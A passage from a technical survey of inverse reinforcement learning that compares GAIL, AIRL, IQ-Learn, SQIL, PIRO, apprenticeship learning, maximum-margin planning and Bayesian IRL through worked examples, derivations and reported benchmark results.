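The first term cancels the benefit of raising the reward on the demonstrator's own state-action pairs, and the second grows without limit as a reward there approaches zero. Substituting the penalty into the conjugate leaves $\mathbb{E}_{\rho^E}[\log(1-e^{-r})]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^\pi}[r]$ to maximise. Now write $d=1-e^{-r}$, which lies between 0 and 1:

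$$\psi^*(\rho^E-\rho^\pi)=\sup_d\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho^E}[\log d(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho^\pi}[\log(1-d(s,a))].$$

This is the log-likelihood of a classifier that gives each pair a probability $d$ of coming from the demonstrator. It is maximized at $d=\rho^E/(\rho^E+\rho^\pi)$, where its value is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $\rho^E$ and $\rho^\pi$, minus $\log 4$.

In each round of training, the learner runs its policy, trains the classifier for a few gradient steps on the new pairs and the demonstrator's, and then improves the policy by reinforcement learning with the reward $r=-\log(1-d)$.

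At the single choice in state $y$ of the running example, the demonstrator plays $a$ with probability 0.881. If the learner plays $a$ half the time, the best discriminator assigns 0.638 to $a$ and 0.192 to $b$, so the rewards are 1.02 and 0.21. A learner that fully optimised this reward with $\beta$ near zero would always play $a$. In the next round only the demonstrator would ever play $b$, so the reward for $b$ would be infinite and the learner would switch to always playing $b$. Arenz and Neumann point out that the convergence guarantee for adversarial training holds only for small policy updates. In practice the discriminator also takes small steps, because the policy's gradient can vanish if the discriminator becomes too good.

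### What remains when GAIL succeeds

If the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, $d$ is 1/2 everywhere and the reward is $\log 2=0.693$ for every pair. A new agent trained on this reward in episodes of fixed length would have no reason to prefer any action. If episodes could end early, it would try to prolong them.

With a positive entropy weight, however, a perfect match is an equilibrium only if the demonstrator acts at random, because under a constant reward the policy maximizes only entropy. In the choice at $y$, the learner plays $a$ with probability only 0.641 at the equilibrium for $\beta=1$, where the rewards are 0.87 for $a$ and 0.29 for $b$. For $\beta=0.1$, the probability rises to 0.839 and the rewards move closer together, to 0.72 and 0.55. An exact equilibrium therefore does give a reward that explains the learner's policy, but that reward becomes flatter as the imitation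 improves. When $\beta$ is small, errors in the discriminator can easily outweigh the remaining differences in reward.

Fitting a value function afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Kang shows that matching occupancy measures constrains only one weighted average of the errors in the Bellman equation. Errors of opposite sign can cancel in that average, so a value function can satisfy the constraint and still imply the wrong reward almost everywhere.

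### A discriminator built from a reward

To keep a reward, the method can build one into the classifier. Finn, Christiano and co-authors did this in 2016, when they connected maximum entropy reward learning with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates samples and another tries to distinguish them from real data. Their discriminator classifies whole trajectories:

$$d(\tau)=\frac{e^{r^\theta(\tau)}/Z}{e^{r^\theta(\tau)}/Z+\prod_t\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

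The classifier compares a trajectory's probability under the 2008 maximum entropy formula with its probability under the learner's policy. Both contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel. The normaliser $Z$ is hard to compute, so the classifier learns it as an extra parameter.

Let $m$ be an equal mixture of demonstrated and learner trajectories. Differentiating the classifier's log-likelihood in $\log Z$ gives the condition $\mathbb{E}_m[2d]=1$, and differentiating in $\theta$ gives

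$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi^E}[\nabla r^\theta(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_m[2d(\tau)\,\nabla r^\theta(\tau)].$$

The likelihood gradient has the same first term, but its second term is the average reward gradient under the maximum entropy model. Guided cost learning estimates that average by importance sampling, drawing trajectories from another distribution and weighting each by the ratio of the two probabilities. The factor $2d$ is such a weight. It divides the model's probability of the trajectory by the probability under an equal mixture of the model's and the learner's distributions. The samples come from $m$, which contains the demonstrator's distribution instead of the model's. The method uses the model's density in the denominator because the demonstrator's is unknown.

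The equivalence therefore requires that the model approximate the demonstrator well, that $Z$ be at its optimum, and that the learner's action probabilities be known exactly. The policy update needs no approximation. If the policy's reward is the log-odds $\log d-\log(1-d)$, the expected total reward is the expected return plus the policy's entropy, minus the constant $\log Z$, which is the objective of a soft-optimal agent with $\beta=1$.

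### AIRL and the advantage

Ratios of whole-trajectory probabilities vary enormously, and *f-IRL* cites the AIRL paper's finding that the trajectory version works poorly in practice. AIRL uses the same construction for single steps:

$$d(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

If $f$ can be any function of state and action, the best discriminator against a fixed policy has

$$f(s,a)=\log\pi^E(a\mid s)+\log\frac{\rho^E(s)}{\rho^\pi(s)}.$$

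For the choice at $y$ the second term is zero, so $f$ is $-0.127$ for $a$ and $-2.127$ for $b$ whatever the learner's policy. An agent that fully optimises $f$ with $\beta=1$ immediately plays $a$ with probability 0.881, whereas fully optimising GAIL's reward overshot. Arenz and Neumann prove more generally that AIRL with an optimal discriminator doesn't need small policy updates to converge.

When the learner matches the demonstrator, $d$ is again 1/2. But now this happens when $e^f=\pi^E$, so $f$ is the demonstrator's log-policy. For a soft-optimal demonstrator with $\beta=1$,

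$$f(s,a)=\log\pi^E(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

This is the soft advantage, the value of an action minus the value of the state in which it is taken. As Kang emphasises, it depends only on the demonstrator's choice probabilities, which economists estimate directly from the logged data.

An advantage combines immediate reward with expected future reward. At the first step of the running example, both actions give zero reward, yet $f$ is $-0.398$ for $a$ and $-1.115$ for $b$, because $a$ leads to $y$ for certain. If the two actions swap effects, an agent that replans with $f$ as its reward behaves just like one that copied the old policy, so it loses the benefit of having learned a reward.

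AIRL tries to separate the reward $g$ from the soft value $h$ by setting $f=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$. The separation is unique only under strong conditions on the reward and the dynamics, which a later section covers.

### Do the biased weights matter?

AIRL's discriminator gradient has the same form as the trajectory version, but with single steps in place of trajectories. *f-IRL* argues that the weights in both methods are biased except at the perfect match that Arenz and Neumann also require. It concludes that AIRL and its forerunner are not equivalent to maximum entropy reward learning and may be optimising something else.

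Kang derives the same condition as *f-IRL* with essentially the same algebra, but presents it as a justification for AIRL. In this derivation, AIRL replaces the model's visits to each state and action, which are hard to compute, with the learner's visits to the state multiplied by $e^f$. The discriminator's gradient then approximates the maximum entropy gradient, while the policy update exactly maximises the expected total of $f$ plus entropy. Kang and *f-IRL* differ on how much this approximation matters.

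One way to settle this is to ask where training stops. Suppose transitions are deterministic and the learner solves its reinforcement learning problem fully before each reward step. In the trajectory version, the learner's distribution then equals the model's, so $d$ is 1/2 and every weight is 1. The reward gradient becomes

$$\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}^{\pi^E}[\nabla r^\theta(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi^\theta}[\nabla r^\theta(\tau)]\Big),$$

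which is half the likelihood gradient. The bias only halves the step size, and training stops at the maximum-likelihood reward even if no reward in the family fits the demonstrator.

Without discounting, the same holds for AIRL when $h$ equals the soft value of $g$. In the earlier A–B example, the maximum-likelihood value of $\theta$ can be a stationary point of AIRL even though the learner still visits $A$ too often at that value. AIRL's discriminator can't use these extra visits to distinguish the learner from the demonstrator, as an unrestricted discriminator would. Lowering $h(A)$ makes the step into $A$ look less like the demonstrator's and the step out of $A$ look more like it, and the two effects cancel.

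These results depend on fully solving for the policy, which practical versions don't do. In the robot-arm comparison in *f-IRL*, the discriminators took 60 gradient steps for every ten episodes of policy training, while the methods with an explicit reward took two. Training a discriminator for many steps against an out-of-date policy pushes it towards a ratio that describes that policy.

Random transitions cause a bias that better optimisation can't remove. In the running example, with the usual reward family as $g$ and a learner that already imitates the demonstrator perfectly, the discriminator needs $f=-1.115$ after action $b$, wherever the coin sends the agent. But the true reward with the true soft values gives $-0.40$ if the agent lands in $y$ and $-1.83$ if it lands in $x$, which is right only on average. The discriminator can fit better by moving the reward from the true $(0,2)$ to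 about $(0.35,1.7)$, so AIRL would move away from the true reward even if training started there. If $g$ may depend on the action at every step, an exact fit is possible, but only with $h$ equal in $x$ and $y$ at the second step. That makes $g$ the log-policy again, up to a constant at each step. Kang describes a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and co-authors that replaces $h(s')$ with its expected value under a learned model of the environment. This removes the mismatch, except for errors in the learned model.

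### IQ-Learn: choosing Q instead of the reward

IQ-Learn, which Garg and co-authors introduced in 2021, needs neither a discriminator nor an inner reinforcement learning loop. It searches over action values $Q$ and reads the reward off the soft Bellman equation:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)-\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\mid s,a\big],$$

where $V_t$ is again the smoothed maximum of $Q_t$. Every choice of $Q$ satisfies the soft Bellman equation for its own $r_Q$, so the softmax of $Q$ is automatically the soft-optimal policy for that reward. The best achievable return is then just $\mathbb{E}[V_1(s_1)]$, and the min-max loss needs no maximisation over policies. IQ-Learn adds a penalty on the size of the reward, in the simplest version a quadratic one:

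$$\mathbb{E}[V_1(s_1)]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_t r_Q\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{4}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_t r_Q^2\Big].$$

By the return decomposition, the first two terms equal $\beta$ times the likelihood loss of the softmax policy. Since $Q$ is unrestricted, the softmax policy can be any policy, so these terms are the behavioural cloning loss with $Q/\beta$ as the classifier's scores. Adding any function of the state to $Q$ changes the implied reward but not the cloning loss. Only the penalty distinguishes between such rewards, and Kang stresses that it favours small rewards but provides no evidence about the true reward.

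At $y$, where the true rewards are 2 and 0, a small $\lambda$ gives rewards near 0.24 and $-1.76$. The gap between them is correct, but both are about 1.76 too low, which changes how much the agent values reaching $y$. A larger penalty also distorts the policy. With $\lambda=1$ and unlimited data, the learner plays $a$ with probability 0.806 instead of 0.881.

Random transitions also make the penalty harder to estimate from a log. The log records one next state per visit, and squaring $Q_t(s_t,a_t)-V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$ instead of the true $r_Q$ adds the variance of $V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$ to the average penalty. More data doesn't remove this extra term, which penalises values that differ between the possible outcomes of an action.

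The likelihood terms also don't constrain values outside the demonstrated states. Suppose the demonstrator in a log always plays $a$ at the first step, and so never reaches $x$ at the second. The cloning loss doesn't depend on $Q_2(x,\cdot)$, so a table leaves those values at their initial settings and a neural network extrapolates them. The implied reward for playing $b$ at the first step is then arbitrary too, because it depends on $V_2(x)$. An explicit reward family can do better if it shares parameters between states, as the taxi model shared its costs between roads.

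### SQIL: constant rewards and a squared error

SQIL (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2020) gives the learner some training in states the demonstrator never visited. It assigns a reward of 1 to every demonstrated step and 0 to every step the learner takes itself, then fits $Q$ by minimising the squared error in the soft Bellman equation. Ignoring the sampling of next states, and weighting the two sources equally, the loss is

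$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_t(r_Q-1)^2\Big]+\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_Q^2\Big].$$

The second term pushes the implied reward towards zero wherever the learner leaves the demonstrated path, which encourages it to return. If we expand the first square and apply the return decomposition with $\beta=1$, half the loss equals, up to a constant, the cloning loss, minus $\mathbb{E}[V_1(s_1)]$, plus half the squared implied rewards from both sources. Chen and colleagues describe SQIL as a regularised likelihood method, which is therefore correct only if the value term counts as part of the regulariser.

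SQIL is also closer to GAIL than its lack of a discriminator suggests. For a fixed set of learner steps, the implied reward that minimises the loss is

$$r_Q(s,a)=\frac{\rho^E(s,a)}{\rho^E(s,a)+\rho^\pi(s,a)},$$

which is the output of GAIL's optimal discriminator. At a perfect match it is 1/2 everywhere, so SQIL's reward also goes flat as the imitation improves.

A value-based method can determine a single reward if it has outside information about reward levels. Kang recommends combining the cloning loss with a squared Bellman error applied only to an anchor action, whose reward is already known. In the running example, $b$ has a reward of zero. At the last step this fixes $Q(y,b)=0$, and the demonstrator's choice probabilities then give $Q(y,a)=2$. One step earlier, $Q(x,b)$ must equal the average of the two later values, 1.41, and the choice probabilities imply that $Q(x,a)$ is 0.717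 higher, at 2.127. Subtracting the value of reaching $y$ from $Q(x,a)$ gives the correct reward of zero for $a$ at $x$. To avoid the variance problem that affects IQ-Learn's penalty, the method trains a second function to predict the average next value and uses it to subtract the variance. The method still recovers rewards only for states and actions in the demonstrator's distribution.

### PIRO and tests of the learned reward

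PIRO is the practical version of Chen and colleagues' algorithm, which limits each reward update. It alternates several rounds of policy improvement with several reward steps. Its penalty rises if the reward changes by much more than a target amount and falls if it changes by much less. The table gives average true returns over five runs on simulated robots, with one demonstrated trajectory per task.

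| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | IQ-Learn | Maximum-likelihood IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 1,632 | 997 | 991 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 418 | 508 | 281 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 384 | 4,158 | 73 | 3,023 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 1,034 | 3,536 | 14 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 221 | 1,299 | 2,251 | 3,826 | 11,873 | 12,587 |

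The most informative comparison is with Zeng and colleagues' maximum-likelihood IRL because, like PIRO, it alternates policy improvement with explicit reward steps. PIRO's advantage over it ranges from 46 points on Hopper to 849 on Walker. The much larger gaps between PIRO and the discriminator methods are harder to interpret because much of the difference may come from implementation. DAC, a sample-efficient relative of GAIL, scored 9,645 on HalfCheetah, over seven times GAIL's score.

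PIRO also outscored the baselines on harder tasks, though it often scored well below the demonstrator. In the smallest of three mazes it scored 25.7, compared with 11.9 for the best baseline and 35.6 for the demonstrator. On a pen-turning task with a robot hand and ten demonstrations, it scored 254. The best baseline, cloning, scored 44, and the demonstrator scored 1,063. Each PIRO iteration took 96–178 seconds, compared with 3–14 for GAIL and 7–57 for IQ-Learn.

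The evidence on stability is weaker, because Chen and colleagues present it only as learning curves, without a summary measure. PIRO's curves are generally steadier than the baselines', but they still fluctuate in the mazes.

Chen and colleagues list the returns in the table under "reward recovery", but those returns measure the policies that the methods produced during training. GAIL, which isn't designed to recover a reward, has the best score on Hopper. The paper compares a learned reward with the true one only on a 7 by 7 grid, where the true reward is minus the distance to a target. Maps of the two rewards look very similar, and PIRO's policy earned $-8.48$ compared with the demonstrator's $-9.24$, but that test has no baseline. Chen and colleagues also trained policies on PIRO's reward in a lunar-lander simulation with added wind. Most landings succeeded, but this test has no baseline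 either.

*f-IRL* uses a more direct test, discarding the learned policy and training a new one from scratch on the final reward. With one demonstration, new policies trained on rewards from maximum entropy reward learning reached 93% of the demonstrator's return on Hopper, 92% on Walker, 96% on HalfCheetah and 79% on Ant. With rewards from f-IRL, the returns averaged over its three divergences were 93%, 88%, 102% and 82%. AIRL's reward gave −3% on HalfCheetah, and the researchers didn't test it on the other robots because AIRL's original policies had reached at most 1% of the demonstrator's return on them. They had tuned AIRL heavily, but they gave every baseline a reward or discriminator that depended only on the state. Under the same restriction, the original policy from the reverse-KL method with an ordinary discriminator reached 94% on Hopper and 49% on Walker. These robots move deterministically,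 so random transitions can't explain AIRL's failure. The alternating optimisation is a more likely cause.

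## Matching performance: feature expectations, margins and priors

Testing a learned reward by the return it produces requires the true reward, which is available only in a simulator. A learner can still aim to do as well as the demonstrator under every reward in the family. If it succeeds, there is no need to identify which of those rewards the demonstrator had.

### A guarantee that does not need the true reward

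With a linear reward, a policy's expected return is $\theta\cdot\mu^\pi$, where $\mu^\pi$ is its vector of feature expectations. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the bound of Abbeel and Ng:

$$\big|\theta\cdot\mu^E-\theta\cdot\mu^\pi\big|\;\le\;\|\theta\|_2\,\|\mu^E-\mu^\pi\|_2.$$

In the running example, the demonstrator with reward $(0,2)$ has feature expectations $(0.082,0.736)$, and a learner that acts at random has $(0.125,0.375)$. The difference between them has length 0.364, so the learner can fall short by at most 0.728 under any reward of length 2. Under the true reward it falls short by 0.723, close to that bound. Under $(2,0)$ the learner would beat the demonstrator by 0.086.

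To shrink the gap, Abbeel and Ng alternate two steps. Given the policies found so far, the learner picks the reward under which the demonstrator beats the best of them by the widest margin:

$$\max_{\|\theta\|_2\le 1}\;\min_j\;\theta\cdot\big(\mu^E-\mu^{(j)}\big).$$

The algorithm then computes the optimal policy for that reward, without an entropy bonus, and adds it to the list. Once the margin falls below $\varepsilon$, some mixture of the listed policies has feature expectations within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's. The agent draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each trajectory and follows it throughout.

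Starting from the random learner, the first reward in the running example is $(-0.12,0.99)$, and its optimal policy always plays $a$. The second is $(0.98,0.20)$, and its optimal policy plays $b$ for a chance of reaching $x$, then plays $a$. Mixing the three policies with weights of about 0.363, 0.563 and 0.073 matches the demonstrator's feature expectations exactly. The mixture therefore performs as well as the demonstrator under every $\theta$, yet the second reward gives $x$ a far higher value than $y$, the reverse of the truth. Abbeel and Ng warn that their algorithm may not recover the reward.

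"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests its algorithm on a simulated highway, where one of its authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles. For a style that avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, the difference between the teacher's and the learned driver's feature expectations has length 0.051 over the six reported features. For a style that tries to hit other cars, the length is 0.187, and the learned driver spent 13.3% of the time in collisions, compared with the teacher's 11.7%.

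The guarantee covers only rewards in the family. The demonstrator described earlier, who plays $a$ half the time at the first step, has the same expected reward as the soft-optimal policy for $(0,2)$ under every $\theta$. But if playing $a$ at the first step also reduced the reward by 1, which no $\theta$ can express, the demonstrator would lose 0.5 in expectation and the soft-optimal policy would lose 0.672.

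### The worst case as a distance

For any reward family $\mathcal{R}$, linear or not, the worst-case return gap is

$$D_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)=\sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big\{\mathbb{E}^{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\Big\}.$$

The largest gap in expected return between the expert and the learner, over a class of rewards, is an integral probability metric. Such a metric is the largest difference in means over a set of test functions, which here are the rewards. For linear rewards with $\|\theta\|_2\le1$, it equals the Euclidean length of the difference in feature expectations. For the class of all rewards between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, it equals the total variation between the occupancy measures, summed over steps.

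A small forward KL guarantees a small return gap. If the total returns under a reward span a range $B$, Pinsker's inequality bounds the gap by $B\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. For the random learner, the KL is 0.334 and the returns under $(0,2)$ span 2, so the bound is 0.817, compared with an actual gap of 0.723. A small return gap does not guarantee a small KL, however. For the demonstrator who plays $a$ half the time, the KL to the policy fitted by maximum likelihood is 0.133, even though the worst-case return gap is zero.

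The min-max loss connects to this distance through its policy player. If the family is convex and compact, the players can move in either order, so

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]+\beta H_c(\pi)-\mathbb{E}^{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\Big\}=-\min_\pi\big\{D_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)-\beta H_c(\pi)\big\}.$$

The causal entropy $H_c$ is at most $T$ times the logarithm of the number of actions, so the entropy term vanishes as $\beta$ goes to zero. The policy player then minimises only the worst-case return gap.

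The reward player's choice becomes less informative as the entropy weight $\beta$ goes to zero. For the demonstrator in the running example, the min-max loss has its minimum, $1.052\beta$, at the reward $(0,2\beta)$. The fitted policy matches the demonstrator for every positive $\beta$, but the reward shrinks to zero with $\beta$. At $\beta=0$ the zero reward is the only minimiser, because this demonstrator is noisy and so is not exactly optimal under any nonzero $\theta$.

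### How errors grow with the horizon

In practice, learners match the expert only approximately, and small errors can add up over a long trajectory. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) derive the worst-case gap between the expert's and learner's returns for three sets of test functions, whose expectations they call moments. If the test functions are rewards bounded by 1 and the mismatch is $\varepsilon$ per step, the gap over $T$ steps is of order $\varepsilon T$.

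The other two sets come from the performance difference lemma, which rewrites the return gap in terms of the learner's action values:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_t\Big(Q^\pi_t(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q^\pi_t(s_t,a)\Big)\Big].$$

The right side averages only over states in the demonstrations, so a learner can try to reduce it offline, as behavioural cloning does. But an action value can be as large as $T$, which adds a second factor of $T$. Swapping the two policies in the lemma gives an average over the learner's states, using the demonstrator's action values. That version needs a demonstrator who answers queries, as in DAgger. Its bound depends on $H$, roughly the number of steps the demonstrator needs to recover from a mistake.

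| Test functions | Must run the learner's policy? | Must query the demonstrator? | Worst-case return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Yes | No | $\varepsilon T$ |
| Learner's action values | No | No | $\varepsilon T^2$ |
| Demonstrator's action values | Yes | Yes | $\varepsilon HT$ |

Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cliff, where one wrong action leaves the agent stuck, losing 1 per step. With $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, a learner that matches rewards to within $\varepsilon$ can fall at the first step with a probability of about 0.001, for an expected loss of about 0.1. A learner that matches action values in the demonstrator's states can fall there with probability 0.1, for an expected loss of about 10, and still meet its target, because the test averages that one error over 100 steps.

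The table compares the criteria at the same $\varepsilon$, but that value can be harder to reach under some criteria than others. An agent that errs with a small probability $\kappa$ at every step on the cliff loses about $\kappa T^2/2$, whichever criterion it was trained with. To keep the loss at 0.1, it needs $\kappa=0.00002$, and Swamy and colleagues concede that this can be hard in practice. Reward matching can also require a much larger search. In a tree with three actions and ten steps, the search covers 59,049 trajectories, while matching action values in given states involves 30 choices. On Swamy and colleagues' simulated robots, cloning reached the demonstrator's performance with enough data, so the quadratic growth is a worst case.

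The choice of test functions can also solve the swerving problem from the discussion of divergences. In a toy drone simulation, the demonstrator passed trees sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. DAgger fitted the average direction and flew into the first tree. A variant whose test functions let it focus on avoiding trees, regardless of direction, got through the forest.

### Maximum-margin planning

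Matching the demonstrator under every reward at once is a demanding target. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, look instead for a single reward whose optimal policy resembles the demonstrations. They add a charge $\ell_t(s,a)\ge0$ for departing from the demonstrated trajectory, such as 1 for each state the demonstrator did not visit, and minimise

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2+\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\max_\pi\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_t\big(r^\theta_t+\ell_t\big)\Big]-\sum_t r^\theta_t(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

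The expression inside $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is the structured hinge loss. It is zero only if the demonstration's reward exceeds every alternative's by at least that alternative's total charge, so behaviour very different from the demonstration must have a much lower reward. The formula is the min-max loss with the charge in place of the entropy bonus. Either term gives the zero reward a positive loss.

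The hinge and likelihood losses can give different rewards for the same choices between two routes. Let $d$ be the first route's reward minus the second's, with $\beta=1$ and a margin of 1. For a trip on the first route, the hinge loss is $\max(0,1-d)$ and the likelihood loss is $\log(1+e^{-d})$. For a trip on the second, $d$ changes sign. If drivers take the first route on 70% of trips, the average likelihood loss is minimized at $d=0.847$, which reproduces that frequency. With a very small $\lambda$, the hinge loss is minimized at $d=1$, and the result would be the same if the frequency were 51% or 99%.

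If drivers take three routes on 40%, 30% and 30% of trips, the hinge loss is smallest when all three rewards are equal. Raising the most popular route's reward by $d$ lowers the loss by at most $d$ on 40% of trips and raises it by $d$ on the other 60%. Under the likelihood loss, the best reward for the first route is still higher than the others, by $\log(0.4/0.3)=0.288$. This is a clear example of the objection by Ziebart and colleagues that margin methods have trouble when no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. In their taxi data, the route predicted by maximum-margin planning shared 75.3% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 78.8% for maximum entropy and 72.4% for a baseline that used only travel times.

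The objection has less force when the right behaviour is clear. Ratliff and colleagues trained a path planner on a single example drawn on a satellite image. Depending on the example, its paths through a region not used in training followed roads or stayed hidden among trees. On a second data set, a classifier that predicted the next move directly was typically 70–85% accurate, but its paths were poor.

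### Averaging over rewards

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which says how plausible each reward is before any data, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the demonstrations. The result, after normalising, is the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), use

$$p(r\mid\mathcal{D})\;\propto\;p(r)\prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{\exp\big(\alpha Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_b\exp\big(\alpha Q^*(s,b)\big)},$$

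where $\alpha$ plays the role of $1/\beta$ and $Q^*$ is the ordinary optimal action value. The posterior keeps track of uncertainty that a single estimate hides. Arora and Doshi describe learners that use it to request demonstrations in the states where they are least sure.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that the policy with the highest expected return over the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. This holds because a fixed policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average return over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward. Using the posterior mean replaces the worst case over the family with an average, which helps only if the prior is sensible.

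Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), prefer the posterior mode, the single most probable reward. In their example, an agent on a chain of five states should always move right, towards a large reward. The log contains the correct action in every state and the prior is centred on the true reward, yet the optimal policy for the posterior mean stays in the first state. The posterior still gives weight to rewards under which the demonstrator made a mistake, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem.

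They also compared methods on grids, using ten trajectories of 50 steps. These are the results for a 24 by 24 grid with 36 features:

| Method | Distance from true weights | Return lost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin planning | 0.85 | 10.74 |
| Maximum entropy | 6.05 | 0.33 |
| Posterior mean, true prior | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| Posterior mode, true prior | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Posterior mode, uniform prior | 4.45 | 0.13 |

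The choice of prior greatly affected the weights but had almost no effect on the return. Maximum-margin planning came about as close to the true weights as the posterior mode but lost far more return, which Choi and Kim attribute to the small data set. The mode's advantage over the mean is less certain, since with 144 features the loss was 0.45 for the mode and 0.54 for the mean.

### Penalties as priors

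Finding the posterior mode means minimising the negative log-likelihood minus the log-prior. A Gaussian prior centred on zero therefore adds a multiple of $\|\theta\|_2^2$, and a Laplacian prior adds a multiple of $\|\theta\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result of Dudík and Schapire that, in the maximum entropy problem, the $\|\theta\|_1$ penalty corresponds to allowing errors in the feature expectations. If each expectation is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the return differs from that of the demonstrations by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1$ for any $\theta$.

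Choi and Kim extend this reading to margin methods. They replace the likelihood with $\exp(\beta f)$, where $\beta$ is now a scale factor and $f$ is the demonstrations' return minus the optimal return. With a Gaussian prior, the mode minimises

$$\max_\pi\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_t r^\theta_t\Big]-\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_t r^\theta_t\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2,$$

which is maximum-margin planning without the charge $\ell$. The equivalence is correct but covers a degenerate case. With unlimited data the first two terms are never negative, so $\theta=0$ is always the mode. Restoring $\ell$ fixes this, and the Gaussian reading of the penalty survives. However, the exponential of a hinge loss is not a normalised probability of the data, so "posterior" is then a loose term.

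If the learner assumes that every demonstrated action was optimal, the likelihood only rules out rewards that would make one of those actions suboptimal, and the prior determines which of the remaining rewards the learner picks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) shows that finding the posterior mode under a Gaussian prior is then a convex quadratic problem. Suppose the demonstrator in the running example always plays $a$, which is optimal only if $\theta_y\ge0$ and $\theta_y\ge\theta_x$. With equal prior variances, the mode is the zero reward if the prior is centred on $(0,0)$, and $(0.5,0.5)$ if it is centred on $(1,0)$.

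### Ordinary action values in the likelihood

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the Bayesian framework works with any model of the demonstrator. The original model uses $Q^*$, so unlike the soft model, it describes an agent that may make a mistake now but evaluates each action as if it will never make another.

Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The soft model gives each route a probability of 1/3. The $Q^*$ model splits the probability equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. If drivers use the three routes equally, a learner with the $Q^*$ model and $\alpha=1$ overestimates the value of the shared road by $\log 2=0.69$.

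The return decomposition also fails for this model. The model's normaliser is a smoothed maximum of $Q^*$, while the next state's value inside $Q^*$ is an ordinary maximum, so the terms no longer cancel along a trajectory. Maximising the likelihood then need not match feature expectations, and the performance guarantee no longer holds. For the soft-optimal demonstrator with reward $(0,2)$, a learner with the $Q^*$ model, $\alpha=1$ and unlimited data learns a reward of about $(0.26,1.89)$. Performance suffers only slightly here, since the learner's feature expectations are $(0.087,0.735)$ instead of $(0.082,0.736)$.

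The optimisation is less convenient too. Choi and Kim prove that $Q^*$ is convex in the reward but differentiable only almost everywhere, because it can have kinks where the optimal action changes. On the taxi data, the $Q^*$ model gave the drivers' routes an average log-probability of −7.91, compared with −6.85 for maximum entropy. The two models were closer in route prediction, sharing 77.3% and 78.8% of distance with the drivers' routes, respectively.

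## Choosing the reward family

Minimising a loss can only yield a reward from the chosen family. In the Google Maps experiments, changing the reward model affected accuracy far more than switching among the soft likelihoods did. At the extreme, a family can be so rich that reward learning becomes behavioural cloning.

### A free reward for every state and action

Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability, and use its log-policy reward, $r_t(s,a)=\beta\log\pi_t(a\mid s)$. At the last step $Q_T=r_T$, so

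$$V_T(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\exp\big(\log\pi_T(a\mid s)\big)=\beta\log 1=0.$$

One step earlier, the future is worth zero in every state, so $Q_{T-1}=r_{T-1}$ and the same sum gives $V_{T-1}=0$. Repeating the argument back to the first step shows that the soft value is zero everywhere and the softmax policy $\exp(Q_t/\beta)$ is $\pi$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this reward myopic because the agent can choose by immediate reward alone. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) make the same check for discounted problems in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

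Every policy with full support is soft-optimal for some reward. If the learner can set a separate reward for each state, action and step, searching over rewards amounts to searching over all such policies. Maximum likelihood then returns the observed action frequencies, as behavioral cloning does, and the transition probabilities do not affect the fitted policy.

The second part of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's equivalence theorem extends this to the min-max loss. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be a class of policies with bounded log-probabilities, and let $\beta\log\mathcal{P}$ be the family of their log-policy rewards. Since $J^*$ is zero for every member of this family,

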